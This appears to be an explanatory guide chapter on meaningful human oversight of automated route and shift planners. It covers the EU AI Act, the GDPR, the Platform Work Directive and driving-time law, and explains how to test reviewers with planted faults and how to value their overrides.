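The AI Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act's formal name, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

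- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For a shift scheduler, the fourth ability means that a manager can give a shift to someone the software ranked last, and that the change stays in place.

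The item on automation bias is the hardest to design for. A provider could put a warning on the screen, but nothing in the experiments on pilots and radiologists suggests that a warning is enough. The provider would have a stronger case if it could show that reviewers using its screen catch wrong rankings.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also monitor the system, manage the input data, keep logs for at least six months and tell affected workers and their representatives about a system used in the workplace.

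The Act doesn't set a minimum time per decision, but a company that gives a manager 36 seconds to review each driver's schedule would struggle to argue that it has provided the necessary support. The logs the Act requires are narrower than the decision record described earlier, because they cover what the software did but not what the reviewer looked at.

### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

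If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a scheduler on the market before the date, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A company buying a scheduler in 2028 should therefore ask whether the product meets Article 14 or relies on this exemption, because a legal product may have no usable override.

The amendment moved machinery, including warehouse robots, out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must add equivalent AI safety requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

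The duty to support staff's AI literacy already applies to ordinary routing software too, if it counts as AI. Providers and deployers must take measures that take into account what their staff know and how they use the system. Since the amendment, they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A sensible start would be to spend an hour showing dispatchers which faults the planner tends to make.

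### When a person's involvement is only a formality

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already includes a legal test of human review and has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

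A driver probably can't rely on Article 22 of the GDPR to challenge a slightly longer round on one day. Article 22 can apply when a driver loses access to work, as a Dutch court ruled in a case against Uber.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after accusing them of fraud. Uber said that the decisions weren't solely automated because specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed them, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, because Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had the necessary knowledge or any real influence on the outcome, and nobody had given the drivers a hearing.

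Uber lost largely because it couldn't show what its reviewers had done in individual cases. A company in its position needs that evidence, and a description of the review team doesn't provide it.

In a related ruling on the same day, the court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data and automated decisions to set pay and allocate rides. Allocation can therefore raise Article 22 questions when it determines how much someone earns. Article 22 is broader than the AI Act's employment category in one respect, because it depends on the effect on the person, regardless of whether the software used their behaviour or traits.

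In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. The ruling made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding a final human step. By the same reasoning, a fraud score could count as the decision if the courier company's staff almost always follow it.

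The EU's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2025, the Dutch authority consulted on more detailed guidance and warned that time pressure, lack of knowledge and unclear computer systems can undermine a review.

In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €825 million. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the case covered 2018 to 2022, when Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently deactivate those whose ratings stayed low. The regulator's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed such decisions first. The case began with a complaint that a human rights association filed in 2020 for more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated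 decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber called the fine disproportionate, said its policies include human reviews and announced an appeal.

Suppose a courier company's software proposes suspending 60 couriers a day, and one employee confirms all the proposals in 20 minutes. That leaves 20 seconds for each, which is too little time to read the courier's explanation or check whether a customer's complaint is true. If the records also show that nobody has rejected a proposal in six months, the company will struggle to prove that a person is making the decisions. A few rejections wouldn't prove it either, but notes explaining why the reviewer confirmed or rejected particular proposals would help a lot.

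### Couriers who work through an app

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end the account or contract of someone who works through a digital platform. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows some automated decisions of this kind if the worker can ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

The directive also requires platforms to have enough people to oversee their automated systems. These people need the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. This protection addresses the fear of blame that stops some reviewers from rejecting a plan. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions, with workers' representatives taking part.

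A courier can ask the platform to explain a decision that an automated system made or supported, and to review important ones. The platform must reply to a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

Mistaken suspensions seem common enough to justify this. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The figures are self-reported and come from outside the EU, so they are only a rough guide to the error rate in the EU.

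Simet and Bacciarelli also cite a 2020 case in which a Bologna court found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A reviewer who checked only whether the system had calculated its scores correctly would have approved those decisions.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the EU Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to an EUobserver count reported in Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli counted three the day before the deadline; their count left out Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances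 transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

The delay matters because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until it is written into national law. A courier in Berlin can use Article 22 against a platform today, but can't normally rely on the directive's stricter rule yet. Platforms that operate in several countries would save themselves trouble by applying the stricter rule everywhere.

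The directive is aimed at platforms such as delivery apps, so it may not cover a traditional depot with employed drivers. A freight company that offers jobs to self-employed drivers through an app should get legal advice on whether it counts as a platform.

### Schedules that a driver can't legally follow

Transport law applies to far more logistics plans than the AI Act does, and most of it is much older.

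In the United States, federal rules forbid a motor carrier to schedule, permit or require a run in so little time that the driver would have to break the speed limit. Suppose a planner allows 4 hours 15 minutes for 300 miles of road with a limit of 65 miles per hour. Even at a constant 65, the trip takes 4 hours 37 minutes, so the schedule is illegal. The carrier also may not permit or require driving beyond the legal hours, which for most freight drivers are 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period after 10 hours off. A separate rule forbids carriers, shippers, receivers and brokers to coerce a driver into breaking safety rules.

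EU law requires a transport company to organise drivers' work so that they can keep to the limits on driving and rest. The usual limit is nine hours of driving a day, with 45 minutes of breaks after four and a half hours at the wheel. The company may not pay bonuses for distance, speed of delivery or the amount carried if the bonuses endanger road safety or encourage violations. Customers and freight forwarders must also make sure that the delivery schedules they agree to in contracts respect the limits.

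These EU limits mainly cover goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes, including any trailer. Since July 2026 they also cover many vans over 2.5 tonnes on international trips. They probably don't cover the depot's vans if the vans stay in one country, but national rules and working-time law still apply.

A plan can meet the driving-time limits on paper but leave the driver no realistic way to keep to them. If a lorry's route has 4 hours 25 minutes of driving before the first break, a traffic jam of more than five minutes puts the driver over the limit of 4 hours 30 minutes unless there is somewhere to stop earlier. If the planner produces routes like this every day, the company has a weak argument that it organised the work properly.

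Australia's Heavy Vehicle National Law names more of the people involved. It applies in most of the country to vehicles over 4.5 tonnes. Under its "chain of responsibility", employers, operators, schedulers, loaders and the businesses sending or receiving the goods, among others, must each ensure the safety of their transport activities as far as is reasonably practicable. Several parties can hold the same duty, and none can transfer it. The law also bans requests and contracts that a party knows, or should know, would lead a driver to speed or drive while tired.

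None of these duties depends on who or what drew up the schedule. The American rule covers carriers that permit an illegal run, so a carrier can't avoid liability by showing that a vendor's software produced the timetable. The EU duty is to organise the work properly, whatever method is used. Software can't hold a legal duty or pay a fine, so the duty stays with the people and companies that use it. It is less clear whether a vendor that runs the planning as a service is itself a "scheduler" in Australia. That probably depends on how much of the scheduling it does, but the operator keeps its own duty either way.

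A dispatcher's approval is therefore no defence for an impossible schedule. Automatically checking every route for speed, driving time and breaks is better protection than a dispatcher's approval, as long as someone compares the planned times with the actual ones and corrects the plan when drivers can't keep to it.

### Duties and evidence

The evidence in this table would help to show compliance, but none of it guarantees that a court or regulator will agree.

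| Duty | Who holds it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design a high-risk system that people can understand, override and stop (AI Act, from December 2027) | Provider | Tests in which users reject outputs and stop the system; instructions that list known faults |
| Assign capable people to oversee it (AI Act, from December 2027) | Deployer | Training records, written authority to override, time allowed per decision |
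| Keep logs and inform workers (AI Act, from December 2027) | Deployer | Six months of logs; a dated notice to staff and their representatives |
| Support AI literacy (AI Act, now) | Provider and deployer | Training materials that match each person's job |
| Avoid solely automated decisions with serious effects, unless an exception applies (GDPR, now) | The company that decides how to use the personal data | The reviewer's notes on each case, the worker's side of the story, decisions that the reviewer changed |
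| Have a person decide on suspensions and review contested decisions (Platform Work Directive, once in national law) | Platform | The name of the person who decided, written reasons, replies dated within two weeks |
| Schedule no run that requires speeding or excessive hours (US) | Motor carrier | Planned speeds compared with limits; drivers' hours records |
| Organise work so that drivers can keep to driving and rest limits (EU) | Transport company, with customers and forwarders responsible for agreed schedules | Planned breaks compared with the vehicle's recorded driving times; changes made after overruns |
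| Keep transport activities safe as far as is reasonably practicable (Australia) | Every party in the chain, including the scheduler | Risk assessments, drivers' fatigue reports and what the company did about them |

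## Testing whether the oversight works

Training records and logs can show a regulator that someone reviewed a company's plans, but not that the reviewer would have noticed a bad one. The approval rate doesn't show this either. Suppose ten of 1,000 routes are faulty. A dispatcher who rejects those ten approves 99% of the routes, but so does one who rejects ten at random and probably lets every faulty one through. The override rate is just as ambiguous, because dispatchers may change many routes when the planner is bad, when they have a lot of information it lacks, or out of habit.

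Companies can easily overestimate how much people review automated decisions. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found that most employers using automated recruitment tools believed people were meaningfully involved in the decisions, when the tools were deciding alone. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator wants companies to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the software and can't show that they assessed its output. Routine agreement alone doesn't show that a reviewer is failing, since the software may be right.

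In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists and experiments as ways to test oversight. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have heard of automation bias. An experiment can measure whether reviewers catch and correct wrong outputs. They warn that experiments take money and expertise, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them. A depot can run a fairly cheap experiment by planting known faults in its routes and counting how many the dispatcher catches.

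### Choosing the faults

The closest model comes from cancer treatment, where software also produces complete plans for a specialist to check. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used automated software to make radiotherapy plans for 20 patients and deliberately entered wrong data for five. As a result, some plans had too high a dose and others had too narrow a safety margin around the target. Five medical physicists reviewed the plans without knowing which errors the test was about.

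The five physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and flagged none of the correct ones. They caught 60% of the wrong margins on average, but no individual's rate was close to that. Two never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also rejected 37%, 69% and 87% of the correct margins.

The physicists who checked the margins either measured them by hand, which is difficult in three dimensions, or redrew them in another program, which produced slightly different shapes. More careful checking would not have solved either problem. A depot should therefore report a detection rate for each type of fault. An overall rate of 65% could mean that dispatchers caught 20 of 20 late stops but only 6 of 20 wrong stop times.

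The depot's past routes are the best source of planted faults. Someone can take a route that ran well last month, change one thing, such as a delivery window or a van's height, and recalculate everything that depends on it. An obvious fault, such as a route with 300 stops, would only test whether the dispatcher is paying attention.

Airports test baggage screeners by using software to add fake weapons to X-ray images. If screeners learn to recognise the fakes, their scores no longer measure how well they would find a real weapon. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. About a third looked artificial in some way or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

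The depot also has to decide what counts as catching a fault, because people can notice a problem without acting on it. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, one radiation therapist pointed out every planted error aloud but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors but revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong. A fault should count as caught only if the van would have left on time with a workable route.

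### Testing during normal work

A separate test session is safer than planting faults in live work, but it can make reviewers look much better than they are. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same images in a test session and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in normal work were found by all six.

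Half of the session's cases had cancer, compared with only about 1% in normal work. The radiologists also knew that the session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But the difference fits earlier experiments on visual search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from such experiments. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, though their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

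For the depot, this means planting faults slowly during normal work. Planting one each morning raises the number of faulty routes from about four in 200 to about five, an increase the dispatcher is unlikely to notice.

A planted fault must never reach a van. Evans and colleagues gave their test cases invented names and blocked them from official reports. They revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to report something abnormal. The depot's software could show the dispatcher an altered copy of van 12's route and hold the original, which a colleague has already checked. If the dispatcher approves the copy, the software releases the original. If the dispatcher rejects it, the screen immediately shows that it was a test, before anyone rings the driver or moves a parcel. The colleague should also confirm before seven that no altered route has reached the loaders.

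The radiologists had all agreed in writing to take part. Dispatchers should know that the depot plants faults and what it will do with the results, but not when the faults will appear. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many fake weapons to retrain and pass a test before they resume work. A depot would rarely have enough data to judge individual dispatchers this way. If five dispatchers share 40 planted faults, each sees eight, and one who catches five could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 31% to 86%. It's fairer to use the results to judge the screen, the time allowed and the checking method.

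Planting faults may itself improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays containing a T and showed them afterwards where it was. But the benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones, so a depot that plants only late stops may train its dispatchers to find little else. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

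### Reading the results

Suppose that after seven weeks the depot's dispatchers have reviewed 40 routes with planted faults and 360 routes later confirmed to be sound. They caught 26 of the faulty routes and rejected 18 of the sound ones.

- The detection rate is 26/40, or 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50–78%.
- The false-alarm rate is 18/360, or 5%, with an interval of about 3–8%.

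This result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 50% to 78%, so a score of 70% on the next test would not show that detection had improved. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many planted faults. For comparison, *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which doctors reviewing each other's treatment plans missed 45% of simulated errors.

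These rates don't show how often a rejection is right, because that also depends on how common faults are. If 1% of real routes are faulty, then 10,000 routes include 100 faulty ones, and dispatchers would reject 65 of them. They would also reject 5% of the 9,900 sound routes, which is 495. Only 65 of the 560 rejections, about 12%, would be justified.

The same dispatchers look far more accurate when faults are more common:

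| Routes they read | Share that are faulty | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| All routes, if 1% are faulty | 1% | 12% |
| All routes at the depot's usual fault rate | 2% | 21% |
| The 12 flagged routes, two of them faulty | 17% | 72% |

The main reason only 12% of rejections are justified is that nearly every route the dispatchers read was sound, though a manager who sees that figure may blame the dispatchers. Reviewers should therefore focus on the places where faults are concentrated, such as flagged routes, new customers and recently changed data.

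Reducing false alarms can raise the share of justified rejections more than catching every fault would. If 1% of routes are faulty, perfect detection would raise that share only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 40%. A dispatcher can avoid many false alarms by confirming a suspicion before changing the route, for example by recalculating the arrival times or calling the driver.

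Review can be worth the money even when few rejections are justified, because a missed fault costs far more than a needless change. Under the review rule, a check is worth its cost when the fault rate is above about 0.6%.

The detection and false-alarm rates measured in the test may also change when faults are rarer. Dispatchers might still be just as good at telling faulty routes from sound ones but become more reluctant to reject any. If their false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 2% as a result, the standard statistical model of such judgements predicts that their detection rate would fall from 65% to about 49%, so about half of the faulty routes would leave the depot. The share of rejections that were justified would rise to about 20%.

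### What overrides are worth

Detection rates leave out what happens after a dispatcher changes a plan. The value of overrides is the cost of the original plan minus the cost of the changed plan, added up over all the cases:

value = sum of (original cost − changed cost)

Suppose a dispatcher overrides the plan six times in a week. One override prevents a €300 loss, and each of the other five adds €40 of driving. Together they save €100, although five of the six made the plan worse. The comparison has to include everything the company cares about, such as late deliveries, overtime and drivers' rest. Otherwise, an override that spares an exhausted driver a third hard round would count as a pure loss.

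The difficulty is that only the changed plan runs. The original plan's cost is a counterfactual, the result of something that did not happen.

Demand forecasts largely avoid this problem, because companies can compare both the software's forecast and the version a person changed with later sales. They call the improvement from human changes "forecast value added". Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, measured it for about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Human changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the change was large. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked.

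Random assignment is the most convincing way to test oversight of routes. The car-parts company used it when it followed its buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others. A depot could carry out a random half of the overrides that dispatchers make to save money, but it should always carry out those that concern safety or the law.

Routes affect each other, so if the depot moves a parcel from van 12 to van 13, van 13 is no longer a fair comparison for van 12. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains that companies with this problem treat a whole city as one unit and switch it between policies over time. A depot could allow cost-saving overrides on some days and not on others. It should choose the days at random, because strict alternation in a six-day week would give every Monday the same policy. One day's policy can also affect the next day's results,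 for example through undelivered parcels.

Testing this can take a long time. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) notes that switchback experiments usually have few data points and small effects. Suppose overrides save the depot €200 a day, but its daily costs typically vary by €800 for other reasons. The depot would need about 250 days of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the saving. Comparing each day's cost with the cost the planner predicted would remove some of the variation and shorten the experiment.

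Simulation is faster. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) runs copies of a simulated ride-hailing service with the same drivers and ride requests but different rules for matching them. A depot could similarly run the original and changed routes through the same simulated traffic. However, if the simulation leaves out the blocked loading bay at the bakery, the original route will deliver there at 8:30 without trouble, and a good override will appear to waste six minutes.

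In a replay, someone uses the driving times, stop times and closures recorded that day to calculate how the original route would have gone. The recorded loading-bay closure then counts in the override's favour. The main gap is that there may be no data for roads that no van used. Replay takes little enough work to apply to every override, so the depot can save random assignment for types of override where the replayed results are doubtful.

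### Planner alone, person alone or both

A company should compare the planner alone, the person alone and the two together. Replay gives the cost of the planner's routes without the dispatcher's changes. The route a dispatcher plans by hand each morning for practice gives a small sample of how the person performs alone.

Leaving out one of the three can mislead. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) cites a field experiment in which an algorithm ordered stock better than human buyers, with fewer products out of stock and less inventory. That comparison can't show whether the buyers would have improved the algorithm's orders. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that outcomes improved when workers could see an algorithm's risk scores. The workers used other information to choose whom to investigate, rather than focusing on the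 children with higher scores. The researchers then used the experiment's data to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, which is safer than letting it decide alone.

The usual benchmark is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means people and AI did better together.

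| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Together against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than they did alone, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The second row of the 2026 analysis is based on only 171 of its 1,955 results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone.

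In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
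|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Research suggests that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer. Dispatchers are usually worse than the planner at ordering stops, so they may also misjudge when to override its order. This concern doesn't apply when a dispatcher knows that a loading bay is blocked.

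Dividing the work between people and AI may therefore be better than having both do all of it. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when they handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across very different experiments.

Feedback on outcomes may also help. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the 2024 data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) and found that participants were told the right answer after deciding in only 10 of the 74 papers. When people saw the AI's explanations but never learned the outcome, they and the AI together did worse, by 0.31, than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and outcomes, they did better by 0.30, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no benefit. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so something else could explain the difference.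 Showing dispatchers each evening how the routes they changed turned out is still easy to try.

Even with newer AI, people working with AI don't always do better than people alone. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, found that teams of researchers with AI help were better than AI-led teams at checking whether social science results could be reproduced, but no better than teams without AI.

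Not every review has to meet the demanding standard of outperforming both the person and the planner working alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats catching errors as a less demanding form of effective oversight. For example, a dispatcher who adds €50 a day in needless driving but stops one van a year from hitting a bridge may make the average plan slightly worse and still be well worth having.

### When the oversight is failing

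Failing oversight often shows in ordinary records before anyone runs a test. The response depends on the cause.

If the log shows that a dispatcher approved 40 routes in two minutes, the dispatcher didn't read them. The cause may be the workload, so the depot should first redesign the review by cutting the number of routes and planting a few faults in the rest. ICO's *Human review* recommends manageable caseloads and suggests "mystery shopping", in which a company gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. A long review time is less conclusive, because the dispatcher may have left the route open while doing something else.

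If dispatchers give blank or vague reasons for most overrides, the depot should replay a month of these overrides. If the overrides lose money, the depot can redesign the screen so that a dispatcher has to enter a fact to change a route. If they save money, the depot should ask the dispatchers what the planner is missing.

**Faults that only drivers find.** When drivers keep reporting low bridges and closed shops on routes that reviewers approved, the depot should check whether a reviewer could have seen the fault. If the information was on the screen, the review needs redesigning. If it wasn't, more review won't help, and the planner should have less autonomy until someone fixes the data. For example, the planner could keep releasing routes to familiar addresses but hold any route with a new one until a driver has confirmed access. Court and colleagues similarly concluded that default values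 and alerts during data entry would probably prevent wrong margins more effectively than warnings in the user guide, though they haven't tested this.

The company should decide in advance which results will lead to a change, or it may explain away a bad result. It should also test again after a major update to the planner.

Sometimes a review adds nothing. If dispatchers reject 5% of faulty routes and 5% of sound ones, they do no better than if they rejected one route in 20 at random. If a redesign doesn't help, the company should remove the review, unless the law requires a person to decide or an unnoticed fault could kill someone. In those cases, the company should stop using the planner for such decisions until it has a check that works. Removing a useless review at least ends the false sense of security that Green warns about, provided that the company notes in the release record that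 nobody checked the routes.
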